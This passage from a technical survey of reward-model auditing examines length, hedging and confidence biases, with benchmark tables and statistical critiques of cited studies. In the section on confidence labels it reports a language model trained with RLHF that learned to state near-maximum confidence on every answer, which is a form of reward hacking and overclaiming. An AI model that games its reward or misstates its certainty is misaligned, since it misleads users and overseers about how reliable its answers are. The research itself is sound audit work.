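Features other than length and formatting might also mislead a reward model. JudgeBiasBench, another benchmark from 2026, divides its "superficial quality bias" category into seven subsets: length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. In research on automated judges, "authority" usually refers to citing sources or experts, and "beauty" to attractive presentation. Assertiveness is a confident tone, sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user, sentiment is emotional tone, and concreteness is the use of specific details, such as figures.

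*BiasReducer* uses the pairs in these subsets that contain a rewritten answer supplied with the benchmark. If only one answer in a pair has been rewritten, the rewriter's tendencies don't cancel out as they do when both are rewritten, and a reward model that rewards or penalizes them will score too low or too high. Some of the features also affect more than style, since a specific number makes an answer more useful if it is right and worse if it is made up.

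A single average over the subsets doesn't show which biases a reward model has, and it may depend on how the testers compute it. *BiasReducer* reports a JudgeBiasBench score of 63.2% for RM-Mistral-7B, while *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 69.0% for a model of the same name. The two papers may have used different parts of the benchmark or averaged them differently.

### Five reward models on three tests

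*BiasReducer* reports how five public reward models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, performed on all three benchmarks before any editing. Guessing would score 50% in every column.

| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard cells | Chat prompts only | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 31.5% | 22.9% | 73.9% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9% | 32.6% | 36.2% | 70.1% |
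| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 16.5% | 20.3% | 63.2% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 58.3% | 19.1% | 50.7% | 57.8% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9% | 30.5% | 34.1% | 70.1% |
| Mean | 52.5% | 26.0% | 32.8% | 67.0% |

The near-chance mean of 52.5% on the hard cells combines very different results. The models average 85% on safety prompts, where the two answers are often easy to tell apart, such as a refusal and a set of harmful instructions. They average 41% on mathematics, 32% on code and 26% on chat. On chat, all five models prefer the more elaborate wrong answer in at least two thirds of the comparisons.

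The overall figure also depends on the subjects' weights. *BiasReducer* counts every prompt equally, and a third of the prompts are about safety. If the four subjects counted equally, as they do in the original RM-Bench results, the mean would be 46.0%. The difference in weighting explains most of RM-Mistral-7B's apparent improvement in hard accuracy, from 34.9% in 2024 to 44.6% here. With equal weights, the new figure would be 37.8%.

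The chat results are less precise than 387 independent comparisons would be, because they come from 129 prompts with three hard cells each. With independent comparisons, the margin of error near 50% would be ±5.0 points. But a reward model that misses an error in one version of an answer will often miss it in the others. If the three results for each prompt always agreed, the margin would be ±8.6 points, so the actual margin is between the two. Auditors can account for this by resampling whole prompts rather than single comparisons when they compute the interval. The scores of 16.5% to 32.6% are far enough below 50% that the conclusion is the same at either margin.

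On Arena-StyleConflict, with 1,000 separate pairs, the margin of error is at most ±3.1 points. Four of the models score clearly below 50%, and InternLM2's 50.7% is indistinguishable from guessing.

The most robust model differs by benchmark. The Skywork model is the best of the five on RM-Bench's hard cells and on JudgeBiasBench but second to last on Arena-StyleConflict. InternLM2 is the best on Arena-StyleConflict and the worst on JudgeBiasBench. Differences in subject matter and labels may explain part of this, but auditors still have a reason not to infer general resistance to style from a good score on one test.

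### Searching for unsuspected features

So far, the auditor has had to choose the feature before testing it. A language model trained by He and colleagues proposes features instead. It reads a question and two answers and suggests what may have led the reward model to score one answer higher, in phrases such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context."

Another language model then tests each suggestion by rewriting both answers. It adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the score. A suggestion passes if both scores move as expected. He and colleagues trained their model to prefer the suggestions that passed to those that failed. For one of their three target reward models, up to 48% of the trained model's suggestions passed, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's and 21% of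 those from an older method with a fixed list of attributes.

Testing each feature by both adding and removing it is a sensible precaution. If the rewriter's polish raises the score of every text, a useless feature will seem to work when the rewriter adds it but not when the rewriter removes it. But the test counts a change of any size, so if each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score for unrelated reasons, a quarter of all suggestions would pass by chance.

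To look for biases in RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues applied the method to 50 pairs. They kept suggestions that passed in both directions and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human preference. GPT-5.5 then grouped and filtered these into six features. The examples below all start from the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy", which answers a question about an updated model that had previously reached 68%.

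| Feature | Change to the sentence |
|---|---|
| Padding | Repeats the same point in other words |
| Prestigious wording | "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" |
| Mirroring | First restates the 68% from the question |
| Broader scope | Mentions related metrics, such as precision and recall |
| Decisiveness | Replaces "can" with "should" |
| Quantified uncertainty | Adds a claim of "roughly 80–90% confidence" |

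An auditor with a standard list of features such as length, hedging and confidence would probably not have tested for mirroring or broader scope. Quantified uncertainty is a hedge that may make an answer look more credible. But it isn't purely stylistic, since nothing in the question supports a figure of 80–90%.

Like other counterfactual rewrites, the ones in the rewriting tests can change more than the intended feature, as some of the published examples show. One answer to a question about why cattle can fly confusingly mentioned wings before saying that cattle can't fly naturally. To make it more direct, the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But the edit also made the answer clearer, which may explain the increase. In another example, the rewriter was supposed to add a question about which kind of waves the user meant. It put this in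 place of an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon, and removing that question could have raised the score by itself.

He and colleagues checked the rewrites by having GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge 50 pairs, and both gave average ratings above 9 out of 10. GPT-5-mini had also written the rewrites, but GPT-4.1-mini rated them almost as highly. These ratings don't replace having people check whether the content stayed the same.

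With only 50 pairs, the search is better at suggesting features than at confirming them. If the reward model disagreed with people on 15 of the pairs and each pair yielded three suggestions, about 11 of the 45 would pass by chance. An auditor should therefore test each of the six features on several hundred new pairs, estimate its average effect with double rewrites, and use a stricter significance threshold because there are six tests. If a feature holds up, the auditor can then use style-conflict pairs to measure how often it makes a worse answer win.

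## Length: from rewarding long answers to penalising them

Length is the easiest style feature to measure, so an audit for length bias can start with a simple control, a rule that always picks the longer answer in a pair. The rule uses only length, so any accuracy above 50% must come from a link between length and the labels.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried this rule on three preference datasets and trained an ordinary reward model on each. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to open questions. Stack pairs technical answers by their upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the developers prompted the model to be unhelpful to get the worse one.

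| Dataset | Longer-answer rule | Reward model | Correlation of length and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

For the last column, they sampled eight answers to each prompt, computed the correlation between length and score among the eight, and averaged the correlations over prompts. A correlation of 0 means score and length have no linear relationship, and 1 means score rises in a straight line with length.

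On WebGPT, the reward model beats the rule by less than 6 points, but similar accuracies don't show that the model mostly uses length. The correlations are more informative. If length and score follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, the longer of two answers gets the higher score with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ) / π.

This gives about 76% for WebGPT, 69% for Stack and 73% for RLCD. The labels favour the longer answer in only 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs, so the reward models seem to score longer answers higher more consistently than their training labels do. The comparison is rough because the sampled answers may differ from those in the datasets.

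Singhal and colleagues found a possible reason when they tracked the reward model's margin on every training pair over several passes through the data. The margin stayed near zero on most pairs, so the model learned little from them. Where the margin was large, the model mostly favoured the longer answer, even when the shorter one was labelled better. Label imbalance is not the only cause. When they discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation on RLCD fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

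A more powerful control is harder to interpret. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a second model, meant to learn only length, alongside their reward model. On Anthropic's HH data, the second model was about 66.7% accurate, almost the same as an ordinary reward model at 66.9%. But it was also a language model that read the answers, so it could have learned much besides length, and its accuracy doesn't show that length alone predicts two thirds of the labels.

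### Training on a reward that favours length

If a reward model favours long answers, reinforcement learning should produce them. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, the average answer on WebGPT grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To see how much of the increase in reward came from length, they sorted the answers from before and after training into bins of 20 tokens and compared the average scores within each bin. Only 2% of the increase remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. When a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model kept answers shorter, 15% of the increase remained.

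They also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gives the highest reward to answers of a fixed target length. Simulated judges built from OpenAI's models preferred the resulting answers to those from before training 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Training with the learned reward models gave 58%, 58% and 63%, so by this measure the reward models were no better than the formula.

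The judges may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens, and the judges preferred these answers only 48% of the time. Answers from the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and did better. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drift ruled out repetition and other easy padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. If so, rewarding length alone can somewhat improve content.

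### Pooled and within-prompt correlations

A raw correlation between length and reward does little to show that a reward model is biased towards length, because longer answers may earn higher scores because they contain more information. Shen and colleagues reported correlations of 0.39, 0.26 and 0.18 for three reward models on the HH test data and took them as evidence of bias.

Pooling answers to different prompts creates a second problem for the auditor. Suppose a reward model scores three answers to a factual question and three to a request for an explanation.

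| Prompt | Length in words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 20, 30, 40 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Request for an explanation | 200, 210, 220 | 6, 5, 4 |

For each prompt, the model scores the shorter answer higher, so the correlation between length and score within each prompt is −1. Yet the correlation over all six answers is +0.83, because the explanations are longer and have higher scores.

If we subtract 5 from every score for the explanations, the pooled correlation changes to −0.83. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change, since it compares only answers to the same prompt. A pooled correlation therefore depends partly on score differences between prompts, which training doesn't determine.

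The remedy is to compute the correlation separately for each prompt and then average, as Singhal and colleagues did. This figure is also the relevant one for best-of-N sampling, which chooses among answers to one prompt. Fein and colleagues scored 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Across five reward models, the average size of the correlation was 0.32 with pooled answers and 0.10 within prompts. An existing method for correcting length bias reduced the pooled figure to 0.04, but the within-prompt figure rose slightly to 0.12.

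The within-prompt correlation still doesn't separate length from content, because the two vary together in ordinary data. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) therefore rewrite answers so that only length or only content changes.

### Concise and verbose solutions to the same problem

Fein and colleagues did this with grade-school mathematics, where a solution can become much longer and stay correct. For each GSM8K problem, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 100 solutions and picked a correct one and an incorrect one, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had the same model rewrite the correct solution with more explanation and context, which raised its average length to 477 words.

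They tested five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and were trained the same way from different language models: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen3 (8 billion) and a smaller Qwen3 (0.6 billion). The fourth, also built on Llama 3.1, comes from AllenAI, the institute behind *REWARDBENCH 2*. The fifth, which OpenAssistant released in 2023, is built on DeBERTa-v3, a much older kind of language model. The first column of the table gives each model's accuracy on *REWARDBENCH 2*, where guessing scores about 25%. The next two columns show how often each model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

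| Reward model | *REWARDBENCH 2* | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.4% | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4% | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8% | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4% | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8% | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

An unbiased reward model would be equally accurate in both conditions. It wouldn't have to be highly accurate, and it could even score a concise solution above a verbose one, as long as the difference never made a wrong solution outscore a correct one.

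All five models fail this test, but in different directions. DeBERTa can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, so its 83.7% in the verbose condition comes from a preference for long answers. An auditor who saw only that figure might think DeBERTa was the best judge of the five. The four newer models lose accuracy when the correct solution is verbose. The AllenAI model, which scores 79.8% on *REWARDBENCH 2*, picks the wrong solution in 19% of problems when the correct one is concise and in 44% when it is verbose. Assuming the model's margins follow bell curves of equal width, making the correct solution verbose removes about four fifths of its average lead. Still, all four newer models choose the verbose correct solution more often than the wrong one.

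Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to the newer models' training data, which the models' developers curated to remove the preference for verbose answers. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't compare models trained with and without the curation. The size of the penalty varies within the Skywork family, so the starting model seems to matter too.

The test has some weaknesses. The incorrect solutions are 13 words longer on average than the concise correct ones, which slightly helps a reward model that penalises length in the concise condition. Also, only the verbose solution was rewritten. The 8-billion-parameter rewriter may introduce a mistake when it nearly triples a solution's length, and a reward model that detects the mistake should lower the score. Adding a fourth answer, the incorrect solution rewritten with the same instructions, would help identify the cause of the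 lost accuracy. If a reward model's accuracy recovered when both solutions were verbose, we could attribute most of the loss to length or to the rewriter's style. If it stayed low, the rewriting probably damaged the correct solutions or made errors harder to detect.

### Why the correlations disagree with the test

The correlations for the same five models show a different pattern. The pooled correlations use answers from *REWARDBENCH 2*, and the others use 64 sampled answers per prompt.

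| Reward model | Pooled | Within prompts, AlpacaEval | Within prompts, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |

Within GSM8K problems, the four newer models appear almost neutral on length, although an auditor would conclude from the pooled correlations that every model rewards it. Yet verbose rewriting lowers these four models' accuracy by 7.5 to 25 points. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that sampled solutions rarely differ in length as much as a solution and its rewrite, so the within-problem correlation is weak evidence of how a model scores a 477-word solution. A longer sampled solution may also contain a necessary step that a shorter one omits, which could offset a penalty for length.

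The direction of the bias may also depend on the subject. All three Skywork models have small positive correlations on AlpacaEval's general instructions. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, another model from the family, usually chose the longer answer in the Arena-StyleConflict pairs, although voters had preferred the shorter one. The same family can favour long answers in conversation and penalise them in mathematics, so an auditor should test both.

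### When people chose the longer answer

Removing a length preference can also make a reward model disagree more with human judgements. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that people want answers of different lengths to different questions. They expect people to want a detailed answer to a request such as "Explain to me like I'm five", but a short one to a question about what makes garlic spicy.

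They trained several reward models on WebGPT and measured how often each one disagreed with the annotator. One was trained the ordinary way. Two used existing methods for removing length bias: balancing the training pairs, and ODIN, which learns separate scores for length and quality. The last used their own method, which learns from each prompt how much weight to give length.

| Training method | Failures when annotators chose the longer answer | Failures when they chose the shorter one | Overall accuracy |
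|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5% | 64.2% | 62.2% |
| Balanced pairs | 44.3% | 37.2% | 59.1% |
| ODIN | 45.1% | 39.1% | 57.9% |
| Prompt-dependent weight | 30.5% | 46.6% | 63.2% |

Both existing corrections more than doubled the failures in the first column. Bu and colleagues call those pairs "length-sensitive" and interpret the increase as overcorrection. But they defined the group by the annotator's choice rather than by the prompt, so a pair counts as length-sensitive even if the question called for a short answer and the annotator chose the longer one because only it was correct.

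A model that favours length will fail less often on such pairs whether or not annotators cared about length. Removing that preference will raise its failure rate, so the original 19.5% is not a fair standard. If the pairs in both groups are equally difficult, a judge that ignores length should fail about equally often in each. By that standard, the two corrections overshot only slightly, by 6 or 7 points.

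We can estimate what balancing changed if we assume that margins follow normal distributions with equal spread and that length shifts them by the same amount in opposite directions in the two groups. The contribution of length falls from 0.61 standard deviations to −0.09, while the contribution of everything else barely changes, from 0.25 to 0.24. So the model's scores reflect content about as well as before. Its accuracy fell by 3 points mainly because it no longer favours longer answers, which we estimate from the ordinary model's results were the annotators' choice in about 59% of the pairs.

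The prompt-dependent method provides better evidence for the claim that people's preferences vary by question. It was only 1 point more accurate than the ordinary model, though, and in four further comparisons, with other datasets or starting models, it did better once and slightly worse three times.

Bu and colleagues also measured a "length effect" using human preferences about topics such as baking and legal advice. They lengthened the preferred answer and shortened the other one, then did the reverse, and took the absolute difference between the reward model's accuracies in the two cases. As with the margin shifts in *DynaCF*, an audit should keep the sign of this difference.

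### Bias or information?

Researchers disagree about whether a reward model should use length. Shen and colleagues treat it as a confound that hides what people want. Bu and colleagues reply that length legitimately influences people's preferences and that removing that influence for every prompt makes reward models worse. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be worth optimising when longer answers are more informative, but worry that their reward models learned little else.

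The disagreement is partly about facts. If people prefer long answers only because they contain more useful content, a reward model that can detect such content doesn't need length as a separate cue. But Kim and colleagues cite studies in which human annotators often preferred the longer answer even when the content was the same. A reward model that accurately predicts these annotators' preferences will reward padding. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the score is meant to predict votes or to stand in for quality, which no test can settle.

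A matched test can show whether padding changes the score and whether the change is large enough to make a wrong answer win. The second result matters even to people who disagree about length. The verbose GSM8K solutions added explanation as well as words, and readers may differ on whether that improves them, but hardly anyone would want a wrong solution to win because the correct one contained too much explanation.

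An auditor could test whether a reward model rewards information or length by writing two longer versions of a short correct answer. One adds a relevant and correct point, and the other adds the same number of words by repeating the answer's existing content. A model that rewards information rather than length should score only the first version above the original. The auditor should run this test separately on prompts where users ask for detail and prompts where they ask for brevity, and sort the prompts before looking at any votes, so that the annotators' choices don't determine the groups.

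## Hedging and confident tone: when doubt costs more than error

Unlike padding, a hedge gives the reader information. If a model is asked for the capital of Australia, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra" gives the same answer as "The answer is Canberra", but also indicates that the answer may be wrong. Whether the hedge improves the response depends on whether the answer is correct. An auditor therefore learns little from the average effect of hedging on the score and has to measure the effect separately for correct and incorrect answers.

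Uncertainty can enter an audit through an answer's hedged wording, through a confidence level stated in the answer, such as "Confidence: 3" on a scale from 0 to 10, or through the reward model's scores. If the model gives Canberra 1.2 and Sydney 1.1, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap into a 52% chance that Canberra is the better answer, which is close to a guess. The model's uncertainty can differ from the writer's. It may score Canberra far above Sydney even when the writer who answered Canberra was unsure.

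All three need testing against correctness, because confident answers may score higher only because they are right more often. Some methods for finding biases can't separate the effect of confidence from that of correctness. In *BiasReducer*, Liu and colleagues choose which style attributes to correct in a new dataset partly by how strongly the scores vary with each attribute, without using labels showing which answers are better. If the confident answers in a dataset are mostly the correct ones, confidence could rank high on this measure.

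### Plain and hedged versions of the same answer

Fein and colleagues ran the matched test on their five reward models with multiple-choice questions from four sources: GSM8K, the exam benchmark MMLU, a set of factual questions called PlausibleQA, and a mix of tasks from BigBench. Each answer came in a plain version ("The answer is ...") and a version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". They require a reward model that is capable at the task to rank the four possible answers in this order, with ties allowed:

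correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong.

The table averages the results over the four datasets. The "plain correct" column adds the reported loss of accuracy back to the next column.

| Reward model | Plain correct beats plain wrong | Hedged correct beats plain wrong | Loss in points | Hedged wrong beats plain wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 40.1% | 9.4 | 33.6% |
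| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 58.7% | 28.1% | 30.6 | 5.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 74.7% | 52.1% | 22.6 | 26.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 72.8% | 45.7% | 27.1 | 5.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76.2% | 53.1% | 23.1 | 12.5% |

The paper reports an average accuracy loss of 22.6%, but this should be read as percentage points, because the losses for the individual models are given in points and average 22.6. The drop is about a third of the accuracy on plain answers.

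In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one in more than half the pairs. In those pairs, hedging the correct answer lowered its score more than replacing it with the wrong answer would have.

On average, all five models also score a plain wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge. For some of them, correctness makes almost no difference. On GSM8K, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version higher for 99.3% of wrong answers and 100% of correct ones. The only exception among the 20 model-dataset combinations is AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, which scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time.

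The hedge also adds seven words, and the four newer models penalised longer solutions to GSM8K problems. Seven words is a much smaller change in length and probably can't explain losses of this size, but an auditor can check by adding a prefix of similar length that expresses no doubt, such as "Having read the question, I can say that". Trying several hedges would also help, because a reward model might penalise "I'm not entirely sure" for sounding like an assistant's excuse, but not penalise "probably".

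### When does a hedge deserve a higher score?

The most debatable part of the required ranking is that a hedged wrong answer should beat an unhedged wrong one. The usual reason is that a warned reader may check before acting. Suppose checking always reveals the truth at a loss of k to the reader, while acting on a wrong answer brings a loss of L. A reader who checks only hedged answers loses nothing on an unhedged correct answer, k on any hedged answer, and L on an unhedged wrong one. If k is smaller than L, these losses give the required ranking, except that the two hedged answers tie.

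Some readers can't check an answer before acting on it. Someone who asks which of two departing trains to take will board the one the assistant names. A hedge doesn't make the wrong train any better, and it takes time to read. A reward model could reasonably score hedged and plain wrong answers equally here, or even score the hedged one slightly lower. But that wouldn't justify scoring a plain wrong answer above a hedged correct one. An auditor who doubts the full ranking should therefore give most weight to the comparison between hedged correct and plain wrong answers, where the reward models also did badly.

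The ranking also leaves open how large the differences should be, which matters when developers train a language model on the scores. Let g be the reward gained by hedging a wrong answer and h the reward lost by hedging a correct one. If the language model's answer is correct with probability p, hedging changes its expected reward by

(1 − p)g − p·h,

which is positive when p < g / (g + h). With g equal to h, hedging pays on answers that are less than 50% likely to be correct. With g three times as large as h, the threshold is 75%. With g only a ninth of h, it is 10%, so the model would learn to answer plainly when it is probably wrong, although the reward satisfies the ranking perfectly. If g is negative, as it usually is for these five reward models, and h is positive, hedging never pays. An audit should therefore report the average sizes of g and h as well as how often each version wins.

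If a reward model adds a fixed bonus for "I'm not sure", it will score the hedged version of every answer higher, whether the answer is wrong or correct. Scoring hedged correct answers higher breaks the ranking, so the full test catches this model, but an auditor who reports only the results on wrong answers would give it a perfect score.

If g equals h, a language model that is right less than half the time scores higher by hedging every answer than by hedging none. This is fair if the model can't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones, because readers should then doubt all of them. If it can, it will score higher still by hedging only the doubtful answers, and readers will also know which ones to check.

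A reward model can follow the ranking only as well as it can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. If it misclassifies a wrong answer as correct, it should score the plain version above the hedged one. Skywork-Qwen-8B scores plain correct answers above plain wrong ones in 76% of pairs, so we might expect a well-behaved model with the same accuracy to score the hedged wrong answer above the plain one in roughly three quarters of cases. Skywork-Qwen-8B does so in 12.5%, so failure to identify correct answers explains only a small part of the gap.

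On PlausibleQA questions that the reward model AllenAI-Llama-8B ranked correctly, it scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version 84.6% of the time. On questions it ranked incorrectly, it scored the hedged version higher 76.5% of the time. The second result violates the expected ranking, which puts a plain correct answer first, but it is what we would want when the model is uncertain. Fein and colleagues treat this pattern as desirable when it appears after they edit reward models to reduce the bias. An auditor should decide in advance whether hedging has to match the truth or the reward model's uncertainty, since a fallible model can't satisfy both.

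### Numbers and labels for confidence

Some developers ask assistants to state how confident they are. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models respond to such statements. They took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, the predecessor of *REWARDBENCH 2*, and changed each prompt to ask for a confidence score from 0 to 10. They then appended a random low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10) score to each answer.

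Two conditions compared two copies of the same answer, one with a low number and the other with a high one. One condition used the better answers and the other used the worse ones, and the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high number in both. Another condition gave the better answer the low number and the worse answer the high one. The worse answer then won much more often than when neither had a number. Without the instruction in the prompt, the reward models still favoured high numbers, but less strongly.

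This test also needs a control, because a reward model might treat "Confidence: 9" as a grade for the answer or score larger numbers higher in general. An auditor could append "Page: 9" and "Page: 2" to the same answers and measure how much of the preference for the higher number remains.

Leng and colleagues also trained language models with reinforcement learning against these scores. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is overconfident in every group, this calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding accuracy to the error gives the average confidence. The table gives average confidence calculated this way for Llama-3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

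| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 71.8% | 20.8 points | 92.6% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 17.3 points | 93.7% |
| RLHF with some prompts asking for confidence | 77.5% | 22.2 points | 99.7% |
| The same, with a recalibrated reward model | 77.1% | 12.1 points | 89.1% |

When some of the training prompts asked for a confidence level, the language model learned to state nearly the maximum every time. It got only 10.5% of GSM8K problems right when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Its calibration error in that test was 89.5 points, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Both results are what we would see if it claimed the maximum confidence of 10 on every problem.

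Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF makes calibration worse. But for Llama, calibration error fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. The implied average confidence rose in all 12, but accuracy rose more in those nine. An auditor who looks only at calibration error could therefore miss increased overclaiming in a model whose accuracy is also improving.

The last row of the table shows the reward model after further training to prefer high confidence numbers on better answers and low ones on worse answers. "Better" here means preferred, not necessarily correct. In some of the mathematics pairs, both answers reached the same result by different reasoning, so it would have been wrong to teach the model that one of them deserved low confidence. For this reason, where the data recorded how strongly one answer was preferred, the training used only pairs with a large gap.

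### Correlating the preferred label with correctness

Fein and colleagues adapted this test, replacing the numbers with "low", "medium" and "high" because some reward models are biased towards particular numbers. For each question, they recorded whether the reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then appended each label to the correct answer, noted which label scored highest, and computed the rank correlation between that label and the model's success on the question.

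| Reward model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 |

To illustrate the best result, suppose a reward model chooses only between "low" and "high" confidence and answers 70% of the questions correctly. If it prefers "high" on 80% of the questions it gets right and still does so on 45% of those it gets wrong, the correlation between confidence and correctness is about 0.35.

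The test doesn't quite match its goal. Fein and colleagues say that an ideal reward model prefers high confidence if and only if the answer is correct, but as they describe the procedure, only correct answers receive confidence labels. An ideal model would therefore prefer "high" every time, and this constant preference couldn't correlate with anything. The test measures whether the preferred label follows the reward model's own success, which is useful to know but doesn't show how the model treats confident wrong answers. To test that, an auditor would attach the three labels to incorrect answers too and compare how often "high" wins in each group.

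A reward model could also get a correlation near zero by preferring "high" on almost every question or by choosing labels at random, and only the first would train a language model to overclaim. As with length, pooling datasets can produce a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them. Auditors should report how often the reward model prefers each label and compute the correlation separately for each dataset.

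### Do people and prompted judges dislike hedges too?

If prompted language models penalise hedges as well, an auditor can't use them as a neutral reference. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests for this. One part contains 2,000 answers to factual questions. GPT-4o added phrases of doubt or certainty to each answer, and people corrected the results. The phrases came from those that a 2024 survey by Zhou and colleagues found language models use most often. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and the answer to be judged, and marks that answer correct or incorrect. Because it has the reference answer, it doesn't need to infer anything from a hedge.

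The table shows results for answers that GPT-4 originally wrote, 844 of them correct and 156 incorrect.

| Judge | Accepts correct: plain | Accepts correct: hedged | Rejects wrong: plain | Rejects wrong: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
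| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Four of the five judges graded hedged answers more strictly, while GPT-4-turbo was slightly more lenient. The added strictness improved accuracy on wrong answers, so an auditor who tested only wrong answers would think that hedging helps judges. These judges are from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones were generally less affected, so current models may do better. But GPT-4o, the newest of them, lost 19 points of accuracy on correct answers.

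In EMBER's other part, the judge chooses between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction. When only the correct response contained a hedge, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.3% and Llama-3-8B's from 77.0% to 46.8%. When both responses contained one, accuracy stayed within four points of the original for every judge, as we would expect if the penalty for hedging mostly cancels out. Llama-3-8B still changed 22.1% of its verdicts, but about as many became correct as became incorrect.

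Every judge also lost accuracy, by 2.4 to 9.6 points, when the correct response contained a phrase of certainty, such as "very confidently", and the incorrect response was plain. So these judges preferred plain statements to emphatic ones and emphatic ones to hedged ones. An audit of confident tone therefore needs plain, emphatic and hedged versions. Comparing only hedged and emphatic answers will show a preference for confidence but not the penalty for emphasis.

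The penalty for expressing doubt can be large enough to change which system looks better. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's responses beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. With expressions of doubt added, GPT-4o's responses won only 22.8% of the time.

People did much better in a small test. Nine annotators, three for each version, judged 100 of the factual answers with the reference answer in view. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for emphatic ones and 87.0% for hedged ones. With so few answers, the margin of error is roughly 4 to 7 points, so the test rules out a drop in accuracy as large as GPT-4o's but not a mild bias against hedged answers.

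*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* doesn't show how people behave when they produce preference data, because it had them compare an answer with a reference. Annotators for a preference dataset often have no reference and say which of two answers they like better. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Australia may well take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge. An auditor could repeat the experiment without reference answers and ask for a preference, which would be closer to how reward models get their labels.

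### Why the direction depends on the training data

Starting from the same language model and the same texts, a reward model can learn to score hedged answers higher or lower, depending on the labels. Suppose that each of 1,000 training pairs contains one hedged and one plain answer, and that hedging is the only feature the model can use. If the hedged answer is labelled better in 400 pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when a hedge changes the score by log(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41. If it is labelled better in 600 pairs, the loss is lowest when a hedge adds 0.41.

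Datasets about truth can favour hedged answers, as TruthfulQA slightly does, and a classifier that learns this preference may look honest to its developer. A model trained on preference data can learn the opposite bias if annotators prefer confident answers.

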